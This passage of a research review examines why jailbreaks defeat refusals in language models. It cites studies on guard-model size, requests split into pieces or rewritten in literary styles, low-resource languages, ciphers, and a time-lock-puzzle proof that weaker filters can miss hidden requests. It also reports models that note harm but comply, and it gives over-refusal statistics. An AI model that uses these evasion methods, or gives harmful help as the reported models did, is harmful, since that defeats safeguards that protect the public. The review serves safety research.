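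Zhu and colleagues also compared 135 strings from the same search, which differed in how well they fooled the guard. The correlation between the guard's score and the main model's loss of accuracy was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Because all the strings belong to one kind of attack, differences in how elaborate the prompts are can't confound the comparison, as they might when ciphers are compared with role play. An attacker could apparently make this attack stronger without making the main model's answers less accurate.

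The size of the tax is another problem for the explanation. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. More generally, a jailbroken Claude model tended to perform like an unattacked one a step or two below it. If a loss of that size were enough to stop a model from recognising harm, the weaker models should fail to refuse unmodified harmful requests. But even GPT-3.5 Turbo refused all the forbidden prompts in the 2024 tests without a jailbreak.

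The reduced-capability explanation could still be right, because an average loss of capability can hide a larger loss on a particular prompt, and a disguised request may demand much more of the model than a plain one. To test this, researchers would need to put a harmful request and a harmless question of known difficulty into the same jailbreak, give both to the same model, and increase the load in small steps. If the explanation is right, refusals will start to fail at a load where the model can still answer the harmless question well, and they will return when the load is removed but the request stays equally well disguised.

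## How much capability does it take to recognise an openly harmful request?

Recognising an openly harmful request takes very little capability if the request is in plain language and developers have trained the model for the task. A guard model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights, whose number is the usual measure of model size) catches more than 90% of openly harmful requests and rarely flags ordinary ones. A general-purpose model 200 times larger does about as well.

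That makes the reduced-capability explanation harder to defend. As the worked example showed, an overloaded model can fail to recognise a harmful request and still give a useful answer only if recognising the harm (threshold r) takes more capability than answering (threshold a).

### Guard models by size

Some developers publish the same guard model in several sizes, so readers can compare sizes while the task and training method stay the same. Alibaba's Qwen Team released Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (0.6B, 4B and 8B). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares these models with guards from Google and Meta using F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a guard flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. A perfect score is 100.

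*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently tested guards and general-purpose models on 1,100 harmful requests from 11 categories and 300 harmless ones, leaving out borderline cases. The table combines the two studies, and a dash means that the study did not test that model.

| Guard model | Size | Average F1, English prompts (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*) | Harmful requests caught (Waibl and colleagues) | Harmless requests flagged (Waibl and colleagues) |
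| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B | 88.1 | 92.7% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4B | 89.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard | 8B | 90.0 | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 79.4 | – | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 75.9 | 70.4% | 2.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | – | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 9B | 70.4 | – | – |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 70.0 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | – | 89.0% | 0.0% |

In the independent test, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard missed about 80 of the 1,100 harmful requests and the 8B version missed about 56. The 0.6B version also flagged about two of the 300 harmless requests, and the 8B version flagged none.

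Where a guard draws the line made much more difference than its size. Qwen3Guard can label a request "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe, and the detection rates in the table treat controversial requests as harmful. If they count as safe, the rates drop to 80.6% for the 0.6B version and 82.3% for the 8B version. (The F1 averages use whichever reading scores better on each test set, which flatters all three sizes.)

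The smallest Qwen3Guard did nearly as well as the largest on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with F1 scores of 99.0 and 98.7 compared with 99.5 and 100. The biggest gap on any test set was about 5 points, on ToxicChat, a set of messages from real chatbot users. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports another developer's comparison across more than ten languages. When controversial content was treated as safe, Qwen3Guard's average rose from 82.6 at 0.6B to 87.1 at 8B, with most of the gain reached by 4B. When it was treated as unsafe, the average fell by a point as the model grew.

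*ShieldGemma* (2024) reports equally small differences within Google's own model family. Measured by an average over all possible cut-offs, the 9B and 27B versions beat the 2B version by only 1.2% and 1.7% on public benchmarks. The 2B version's low 18.3% in the table is compatible with this result if the model ranks requests reasonably well but its normal cut-off is very strict.

Results from general-purpose models are the clearest sign that a model can miss a harmful request it is capable of recognising. Waibl and colleagues used a short prompt to ask each model to label requests as harmful or not. The open model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of the harmful requests and GPT-5.2 caught 89.5%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 74.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 64.6%. Haiku is more capable than a 0.6B guard, and it caught 92.1% of harmful *answers* in a companion test. A longer prompt about usage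 policy raised Sonnet's accuracy on requests by 10 points. Part of the gap between models probably comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful. For example, one request labelled harmful was about how to avoid being recognised at a group sex event, which many developers would let a model answer.

The smaller gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on almost a fifth of the requests, mostly because it wrote a refusal where the prompt asked for a label. Waibl and colleagues left these responses out of its detection rate of 61.9%, although a model that refuses to classify a request has presumably detected something wrong with it.

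### Cheap screening in practice

Anthropic has built a system around the idea that a weak classifier can do most of the screening. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes several versions, all trained to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

One version runs two classifiers in sequence. The first is about a third the size of the second, which is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier reads all traffic and passes on the roughly 10% that looks suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because flagged exchanges go to the better classifier instead of being refused immediately. Together with other engineering changes, this cut computation to less than a fifth of what a single large classifier uses. Human testers found serious vulnerabilities at nearly the same rate in both systems.

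The next version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the activations of the model under protection. At each token the probe computes

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, W and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens before applying σ, so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. They estimate that such a probe on a 27B model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4B classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

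Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak Claude. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. The probe let through fewer attacks than the small classifier and almost as few as the fine-tuned Haiku, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either. The final system combines the probe with the Haiku classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

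These attacks are harder to recognise than plain requests, so the test is conservative for plain requests. But the small amount of compute the probe uses does not measure r, because a large model has already processed the text by the time the probe runs, and a jailbreak that disrupted this processing could mislead the probe as well. The result shows that a verdict takes very little extra compute once a capable model has processed the request. It is less clear how much of that processing the verdict needs. The probe did worse when Cunningham and colleagues gave it fewer layers, but in the model that Azizi and colleagues studied, which runs text through the same layers in repeated loops, harm was already detectable after one loop.

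### A threshold that moved

An older result appears to put the minimum far higher. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters on questions that invite stereotypes. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab with a phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using it. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. The researchers also asked the questions with an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and in a further condition had the model first write out how it might do so.

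Models with at least 22 billion parameters could correct themselves. At 175 billion, instructing the model to avoid bias and having it write out its reasoning cut the bias score by 84%. Ganguli and colleagues believe that models of this size have acquired the ability to follow instructions and to learn complex concepts of harm such as discrimination.

A year and a half later, *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reported similar tests on open models and put the threshold at 3.8B parameters. The model of that size, Microsoft's Phi-3, beat every Llama 2 model, including the 70B one, on the same kind of stereotype questions. The paper credits Phi-3's safety training. A 1B model failed, and the instruction sometimes made its answers worse.

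The smallest models seem to have failed because they had trouble following instructions, rather than because they lacked moral understanding. The two below 1B could not produce an answer in the required format. When Liu and colleagues put the correct answer into the instruction, the models from 3.8B upwards scored perfectly, but the smaller ones still did not. The models also came from different developers, so differences in training could explain much of the apparent effect of size. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of feedback when they correct themselves.

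Neither threshold is an estimate of r. Following an instruction to avoid stereotypes when answering an ambiguous question is a different task from recognising that someone wants help with a crime. The minimum model size also fell from 22B to 3.8B parameters with newer models and better training, so neither figure is a fixed minimum of capability.

### Flagging, explaining and telling apart

A guard can flag a request without being able to say why. Most of the guards that *TRACE* (2026) compares, including all three sizes of Qwen3Guard, give no explanation for their verdicts. YuFeng-XGuard explains its verdicts even at 0.6B, but a model can learn to give explanations or cite ethics as a matter of style, without working out what is wrong with the request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds large and erratic differences in how models word their refusals. The share of refusals that include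 an apology rises from 14% in Qwen3-8B to 61% in Qwen3-32B, while the 8B and 70B Llama models refuse in nearly identical ways.

A better test is whether an explanation helps the model that wrote it. Liu and colleagues had models explain how to avoid a stereotype, then answer with that explanation in context. Only the 70B model improved on every task, and the 13B model did worse with its own explanation than with a simple instruction. So writing a useful explanation may take much more capability than giving a verdict, though this evidence concerns stereotypes and models that are several generations old.

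Telling a harmful request from a harmless lookalike is also harder than just flagging harmful requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains that the standard benchmarks for over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, consist of harmless prompts with risky-sounding words. False-alarm rates depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used. Qwen3Guard flagged under 1% of the harmless requests in the independent test. But on another set of harmless prompts, *Exstill* (2026), a processor report that also evaluates guard models, found rates of 17.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.8% of that set but missed far more harmful content.

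Larger guard models don't reliably make fewer of these mistakes. On one set of harmless legal cases in *Poly-Guard* (2025), the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 62.5% and the 8B version flagged 82.5%. ShieldGemma flagged none at either 2B or 9B, but this is weak evidence that it can tell harmless requests from harmful ones, because the 2B version also lets most harmful requests through.

Evidence on whether larger chat models over-refuse less is mixed. *FalseReject* (2025) finds no consistent link between size and over-refusal. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 78% of the paper's harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, while Llama 3.1 405B complied with 56%. In *aiXamine* (2025), however, the larger model over-refuses less in both the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. A high compliance rate on harmless prompts is weak evidence by itself that a model can recognise harmful ones, since a model that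 never refuses would score 100%.

Training choices can easily outweigh any effect of model size. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares different ways of writing the answers used to train models to refuse. Answers that gave only the reasons for refusing led to the fewest false refusals, and including an explicit statement of refusal led to more, at a similar level of safety. The same pattern appeared in models from 2B to 72B parameters.

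Some evidence suggests that capability helps when harmless requests are hard to tell from attacks. Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in jailbreak-style prompts and compared six pairs of general-purpose models, each pair from a single developer. In five pairs, the larger or newer model raised fewer false alarms. In three of those five, it also caught fewer real attacks, so it may just have been more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, was better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling the two apart, as it flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, down from 25.6%, and caught slightly more attacks.

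If telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous takes more capability than flagging does, a mildly degraded model might start to refuse the harmless ones while still catching the harmful ones.

### How tests flatter small models

Small guards perform well partly because larger models helped produce their training labels. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples, using models with up to 235 billion parameters to label them and then a 32B model to help correct the labels. This doesn't undermine the case for a low r, because r concerns the capability needed to apply a classification, not to invent one. But a model the size of the 0.6B guard would probably do much worse without this training.

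A more serious worry is that a guard may rely on keywords. The Qwen Team generated training prompts from lists of words such as "bomb" and "TNT". To stop the guard from relying on irrelevant words, they paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake. This teaches a model to ignore "make", but "bomb" still separates the pair. A test that uses only clear-cut cases, as *BELLS-O* does, won't show whether a guard has learned little more than vocabulary.

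A harmful request is open partly because of the words it uses. If a few words are enough to identify most such requests, recognising them takes little capability. It doesn't follow that it is as easy to classify requests that lack those words, or harmless ones that contain them.

Test data can also favour particular models. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, Mistral's 3B model scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system. An uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic part of the test, and they suspect that the 3B model picked up statistical traces of the related model's writing. After another model paraphrased the 380 synthetic harmful prompts, the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. That three-point drop is larger than the difference between the 0.6B and 8B versions of Qwen3Guard. A further 40% of the harmful prompts in most categories came from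 existing safety datasets, which a guard's developers may have used for training.

Comparisons with general models have a similar bias. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports that a compressed 1B guard model, small enough to run on a phone, had a higher F1 score and fewer false alarms than GPT-4 in English. But the test used Meta's internal dataset, and GPT-4 had not been trained or adapted for it.

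### Is recognising cheaper than answering?

Even allowing generously for these biases, r looks low for open requests. Whether it is below a depends on the request. A 0.6B model can flag a question about engineering a pathogen, but it is very unlikely to have the expert knowledge needed to answer it usefully. An abusive message takes hardly any skill to write, so for that request a may be no higher than r. None of these studies measured both thresholds on the same model, so it is an inference that r is below a for technical requests, though a fairly safe one. It means that general degradation severe enough to stop a model from recognising such a request would also stop it from giving a useful answer.

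The main weakness in this argument is that it treats a large model under load like a small guard. The guard uses its whole network for one task, and its developers trained it to do that task at its size. A chat model has to notice the harm while it works on an answer, and its developers may not have trained it to keep classifying when a prompt ties up most of its capacity. It could therefore fail to recognise harm with more capacity left than the guard results suggest. Only experiments that degrade a chat model directly can settle whether it does.

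Even though recognising an openly harmful request takes little capability (a low r), reduced capability could still explain jailbreaks in two ways. Refusing may take more capability than recognising, and a disguise can raise r well above its level for open requests, perhaps above what a weaker guard model has.

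## What happens when the harm is disguised or has to be inferred?

Models that refuse an openly harmful request often answer it when its harmful purpose is disguised or has to be inferred. The reduced-capability explanation is most likely to hold here, because a disguise can make recognising the harm (threshold r) require more capability than answering (threshold a). A few results match its predictions closely, but most of them come from one family of open models. In many other cases, the disguise works without any loss of capability, or the results fit mismatched generalisation equally well.

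### Harm that the model has to piece together

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests from a standard set. In the control condition, the prompt contained the request word for word. In the other conditions, the researchers split the request into pieces and ended the prompt with a neutral instruction to put the information together.

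They arranged the pieces in three ways. The simplest had two pieces that completed each other, and the next had three that the model had to connect in order. The hardest had four, which the model could connect only by inferring an idea that none of them stated. They tested each version on its own and with its pieces scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from unrelated books.

Another language model graded each response from 1 to 5 for how fully it met the original request, and only a 5 counted as unsafe, so confused or half-useful answers counted as safe. The failures in this study are therefore cases where the model apparently gave a complete harmful answer, as the fourth premise of the explanation requires.

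When the request appeared word for word, 100% of responses were safe with no extra text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of extra text, and 95% with 64,000. When the models had to piece the request together, the figures were 55%, 43% and 42%.

In the worked example's terms, splitting the request raises r, and the book text adds load. Splitting alone caused a drop of 45 percentage points. The first 16,000 tokens of book text caused a further drop of 12 points, and the next 48,000 caused a drop of only one more. On average, then, the disguise had a much larger effect than the load.

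The models differed greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave safe responses to fewer than 10% of the split requests even without extra text, so adding text could hardly lower its rate. GPT-5.2's rate stayed between 67% and 92% in every split condition. Qwen3-Next's rate on the hardest arrangement rose from 29% to 64% as the text grew, perhaps because the model could no longer work out what the request was.

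### Did the models know what they had pieced together?

A response that scored a 5 fulfilled a request that the prompt never fully stated, so the model must have inferred the objective at least well enough to answer. The score does not show whether the model also recognized that the objective was harmful.

Fu and colleagues split up harmless requests in the same way to test whether models could reconstruct the objective. The table shows their results for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The first three columns of numbers give the share of harmless objectives it reconstructed, and the last three give the share of its responses to harmful objectives that were safe.

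| How the request appears | Harmless, no extra text | Harmless, 16k tokens | Harmless, 64k tokens | Harmful, no extra text | Harmful, 16k tokens | Harmful, 64k tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word for word | 95% | 90% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Two pieces | 100% | 100% | 95% | 91% | 65% | 53% |
| Three pieces | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 76% | 51% |
| Four pieces | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 59% | 40% |

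This is close to the experiment that the research on the jailbreak tax lacked. The disguise stays the same while the load increases, and a harmless task tests whether the model can still do the work. With four pieces, safe responses fell from 86% to 40%, but the model still reconstructed every harmless objective. Without the extra text, it handled equally disguised requests safely most of the time. The larger gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern.

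Mismatched generalisation doesn't easily explain this result. gpt-oss-20b gave safe responses to 99% of the word-for-word requests at 64,000 tokens, so length alone didn't stop it from refusing. This is evidence against the possibility that models never learned to refuse in very long prompts because safety training included few of them.

The harmless task, however, was so easy for the model that the scores don't show whether effective capability fell, or by how much. Reconstructing an objective is also less work than answering well. At 64,000 tokens, the model did worse on harmless requests stated word for word (75%) than on those split into four pieces (100%), which is hard to explain if the score measures only how difficult the request is to find and understand.

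### What more reasoning changes

The gpt-oss models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. If refusals fail because the model has too little spare capability, more reasoning should restore them without changes to the prompt or training.

Increasing the reasoning effort restored many of the safe responses. On split requests with 64,000 tokens of extra text, gpt-oss-120b responded safely 12% of the time at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without the extra text, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%. Extra reasoning helped more when the model had the extra text to process, as the reduced-capability explanation predicts.

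Fu and colleagues also examined the written reasoning behind 900 gpt-oss-20b responses to requests that were split into parts and accompanied by 16,000 tokens of extra text. They sorted the unsafe responses into those that showed no recognition of the harm and those in which the model noted a concern but complied anyway.

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not recognised | Concern noted, but complied |
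| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, failure to recognise the harm accounted for more than three-quarters of the unsafe responses. High effort cut these failures by more than 80% but only halved the other kind, which looks more like a problem with the refusal step or with competing objectives. Fu and colleagues suggest that reconstructing the objective and recognising its harm may compete for a limited reasoning budget, which is nearly the same as the third premise of the reduced-capability explanation.

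This is the most persuasive evidence for the explanation so far, but a model that reasons for longer may also restate the request in plain words, which makes it more familiar. A model can also represent harm internally without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so some responses in the "not recognised" column may belong in the next one.

Extra safety training also helped, although it did not increase the model's capacity. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave safe responses to 34% of split requests. Two versions with different kinds of extra safety training did so for 82% and 55%, but they also refused 41% and 36%, respectively, of harmless prompts with risky-sounding words, up from 1.6%. The training may have made the models more likely to refuse in general rather than better at recognising harm that has to be inferred.

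### The same request in another style

A harmful request can also stay whole but lose the words that usually identify it as harmful. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests in literary and scholarly styles, then tested 31 models from 11 developers. The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the original requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones, with rates between 37% and 65% depending on the style.

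Every developer's models did worse on the rewritten requests, though by different amounts. Anthropic's models gave unsafe answers to about 17% of them and OpenAI's to about 42%, while several other developers' models did so for more than 65%. Unsafe answers became more common in every category of harm.

Galisai and colleagues conclude that refusals depend too heavily on the surface form of a request. This fits the suspicion that small guard models rely partly on keywords. If they do, a disguised request that avoids those keywords could get past a model even when its capability is intact.

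The study can't show how much load contributes, because the rewriting both made the wording unfamiliar and gave the model a demanding interpretation task. Galisai and colleagues designed the prompts to exploit both mismatched generalisation and competing objectives. They did not rewrite harmless questions in the same styles, so they could not measure how much the rewriting impaired the models. They also did not test whether models recognised the harm, and their judges labelled answers only as safe or unsafe, without grading how useful they were.

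Comparing styles could help distinguish the three explanations. Researchers could measure how much each style lowers accuracy on harmless questions, then check whether the styles that lower it most also prevent the most refusals. Without that comparison, the 28-point gap between the most and least effective styles is compatible with all three explanations.

### Languages with little training data

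An openly harmful request in Yoruba is plain to a Yoruba speaker but harder to understand for a model trained on little Yoruba. Translation therefore lowers the model's capability without adding a story or a conflicting instruction. If reduced capability causes the failures, refusal rates and answer quality should both fall, with refusal rates falling first.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, translated harmful prompts into languages with plenty of training data, such as Spanish and Chinese, and languages with little, such as Hausa and Igbo. GPT-4 gave fewer relevant responses in the second group, and more of those were harmful. It gave relevant responses, which include refusals, to 98–100% of prompts in the first group and 65–82% in the second. Of these relevant responses, 0–2% were harmful in the first group and 25–38% in the second. In Igbo, 72% of responses were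 relevant and 38% of those were harmful, so GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to about 27% of Igbo prompts.

Within the second group, however, the two measures were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of about 0.05 across the nine languages with published figures. GPT-4 gave the fewest relevant responses in Kamba, but its harmful rate was higher in Javanese, where it gave many more relevant ones. A small translation model translated the prompts and the answers, and GPT-4 itself did the grading, so errors in either step may have obscured the relationship.

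Shen and colleagues also tested whether a lack of safety training explained the gap between languages. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same examples of harmless behaviour in several languages. The rate of harmful responses fell from 77% to 57% in languages with plenty of data, but only from 80% to 71% in languages with less data, so balanced training widened the gap.

Extending safety training to these languages mostly didn't fix the problem, although mismatched generalisation predicts that training on a new kind of input should. In a related experiment, the researchers trained a reward model, which scores answers during training, to tell ethical responses from harmful ones. It chose correctly 63% of the time in the first group of languages and 49% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. The underlying model was apparently too weak in these languages to learn the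 classification.

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining, but their direct test gives this little support. Further pretraining on multilingual text, followed by the same safety training, lowered the harmful rate by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, so the gap between them stayed the same. The experiment also used a small model from 2023, and a stronger model might learn much more from the same examples.

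Recent studies distinguish more carefully between misunderstanding a prompt and refusing it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 openly harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers judged a sample of the responses for refusal, harm and understanding of the prompt. The table shows the change from English to Yoruba.

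| Model | Refused | Understood | Harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 98% → 92% | 13% → 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% → 1% | 50% → 72% | 18% → 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% → 0% | 74% → 31% | 16% → 31% |
| Aya 101 | 5% → 0% | 68% → 28% | 60% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 0% | 82% → 8% | 34% → 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% → 1% | 99% → 8% | 13% → 1% |

GPT-4o mini surely doesn't understand Yoruba better than English. In English, the shares of prompts it refused and "understood" add up to almost 100%, so the annotators probably scored many of its plain refusals as showing no understanding. Even so, it understood at least 72% of the Yoruba prompts and refused only 1%.

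The table closely resembles the pattern in the worked example, where a given jailbreak fails on weak models, succeeds on middling ones and fails again on strong ones. Qwen3 32B could hardly read Yoruba and gave almost no harmful answers. GPT-4o mini could read it well enough to answer but almost never refused. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything and refused more than half the prompts. However, six models are too few to establish this pattern, and Google may simply have given Gemini more safety training in African languages.

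A larger comparison suggests that when a change of language stops a typical model from refusing, it usually also stops the model from giving a useful harmful answer. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 16 models in English and six African languages. On average, refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages. Harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, while off-target responses, which neither refused nor helped, rose from 6.1% to 20.1%.

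Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception. Akinode and colleagues translated a set of standard harmful requests without further changes, and Haiku gave harmful answers to 2% of them in English, 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yoruba. The rates for Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model from the same developer, were 2%, 1% and 7%. Swahili has the most training data of the African languages in the study, and Yoruba is among those with the least. It seems that in Yoruba, Haiku can still answer harmful requests but often fails to recognise or refuse them.

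These figures are rough because the language model that graded the responses agreed with native speakers only 65% of the time. Off-target responses also don't always mean that the model misunderstood the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them to 22% of the English prompts, which it could certainly read, so some were probably polite ways of not helping.

Mixing English into the African-language prompts made them easier for models to follow. Off-target responses became less common, but harmful answers did not increase overall and fell slightly for most models. So the models refused many of the additional prompts they understood. The reduced-capability explanation predicts this, but so does mismatched generalisation, because safety training covers English words best.

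Other evidence shows that models often can't judge a request because they don't understand its goal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a test in which models had to summarise the harmful goal of a prompt in English. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals when the prompts were in English, but only 10.0–48.4% in four languages with less training data. Larger models identified 60.1–94.7% in those languages.

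Measurements of activations support the same conclusion. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) finds that a refusal direction from one language works in others, but that in many of them models separate harmful prompts poorly from harmless ones. The mechanism for refusing seems to carry over between languages better than the ability to recognise harmful prompts. This evidence covers few of the languages that have little training data, and *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) questions whether an unusual result for Yoruba holds for such languages in general.

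Two gaps in training could produce the same failures. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) explains that too little pretraining in a language could weaken a model's recognition of harmful content, while too little safety training could weaken the refusal that should follow. To tell them apart, developers would have to disclose how much of each kind of training a model had in each language. In better-supported languages, there may be little difference from English to explain. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a multilingual testing exercise with human annotators, found that safeguards outside English tended to lag only slightly behind, though protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area.

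### Why a cipher needs a capable reader

A cipher can jailbreak a model only if the model can decode it. Stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't, so greater capability can expose a model to more attacks of this kind.

Mismatched generalisation and reduced capability could each explain why a model answers a harmful request written in cipher. The cipher may have appeared in pretraining but not in safety training, or working in cipher may make the model worse at recognising harm while leaving it able to answer.

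Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that models can translate a cipher accurately and still reason badly in it. A model might therefore recover the literal meaning of a request but fail to infer that it is harmful. However, its answer would also suffer if it required several steps of reasoning. If the model instead translates the request first and then reasons in plain text, it should regain its ability both to recognise the harm and to answer. This weakness is therefore most useful to an attacker when the harm is hard to recognise but the request is easy to fulfil.

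Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model to refuse harmful requests in one cipher and then testing it on others. If mismatched generalisation is the main cause, the training should restore refusals in that cipher, however hard it is to decode. If reduced capability is the main cause, refusals should stay weak in any cipher that is hard to decode, whether or not the model was trained on it. The language experiments on Llama 2 come closest to this test. Their results favour reduced capability, but the model could barely follow instructions in those languages.

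### Filters that are weaker than the model

Wei and colleagues called for safety-capability parity because a weaker filter can miss what the main model reads easily. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a theoretical proof that, for some models, no sufficiently weaker filter can work.

The theorem concerns a filter that reads each prompt and decides whether to let it through. The filter must run significantly faster than the model and accept nearly all innocent prompts. It can learn from the model's responses during training, but it can't use the model's internal workings. Ball and colleagues show that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that such a filter can't distinguish from innocent ones.

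The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n, and n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. (This r is just a number, not the threshold for recognising harm.) As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r again and again, t times in a row, and extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut, by first replacing 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

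As a small example, let p = 3 and q = 11, so n = 33, and let r = 2 and t = 10. The slow way takes ten squarings modulo 33 and gives 16. The shortcut replaces the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by 20, and 2^4 is also 16. With very large primes and a very large t, the slow way can take more time than the filter has.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the solution to the puzzle unlocks it. The encrypted request looks like random data, so the attacker can use it in place of the random choices a language model makes as it writes. This produces an innocent-looking prompt with the request hidden inside. The main model recovers the data, solves the puzzle and follows the request. The filter can't distinguish the prompt from any other because it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.

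The result depends on such puzzles existing, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved. It also requires enough variety among innocent prompts to hide the data. Most importantly, it shows only that some model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues construct that model specifically to find and obey hidden requests. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them.

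Giving the filter as much computing power as the main model wouldn't always be enough. Ball and colleagues also consider models that cooperate with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a filter much more powerful than the model can't detect the hidden requests in any practical amount of time, because it lacks the key rather than the capability.

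The main theorem supports only a limited form of the reduced-capability explanation, because the filter's capability is too low from the start and the prompt doesn't reduce it. The theorem also doesn't explain why a model's own refusals fail, because the model in the proof follows any request it decodes. A model with refusal training might decode the request, recognise the harm and refuse.

Real systems also have defences that the theorem doesn't rule out. One is a probe on the main model's activations, since the theorem applies only to filters that can't access them. A filter on the model's answers may also help, since a hidden request can still produce a plainly harmful answer. Ball and colleagues prove that filtering answers can be impossible, even for a filter that runs longer than the model, but only when the harm in the answer is itself hidden. They note that building a filter is trivial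 if harmful answers are easy to recognise.

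## Does refusal fail when a model runs with less computation or with added noise?

Refusal often fails when a model has less computation or noisier activations. In the clearest case, a small model running at half its normal depth keeps 89% of its accuracy on maths problems but gives harmful help five times as often. It still recognises harmful requests, so the failure seems to be in the refusal step. The results for other kinds of damage are less clear, and a badly damaged model can't give a useful answer to any request.

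Most of these experiments lower the model's capability directly (C in the worked example) and use harmful requests in plain language, with no jailbreak.

### Running a looped model for fewer loops

Most language models pass text through a stack of layers once, and each layer has its own weights. A recurrent-depth model reuses one block of weights several times, feeding the block's output back in as its input. Each pass is called a loop. In symbols,

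hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, x),

where x is the input text, f is the reused block and hₖ is the model's internal state after k loops. After the last loop, a final layer turns the state into a prediction of the next token. Because every loop uses the same weights, whoever runs the model can choose the number of loops, and fewer loops make it cheaper and faster.

Azizi and colleagues used this to reduce a model's computation without changing its weights. They tested four versions of Ouro, a model trained with four loops. Its 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameter sizes each come in a standard version and a "Thinking" version with extra reasoning training. They also tested Huginn-0125, which repeats only its middle layers and averaged 32 repetitions during training.

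The researchers gave the models 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from public test sets. Half of the harmless prompts matched harmful ones by topic, so a model couldn't tell harmful from harmless by topic alone. They classified the answers with the 4B version of Qwen3Guard and supplemented its verdicts with a search for stock refusal openings. They also tested each model on 120 grade-school maths problems.

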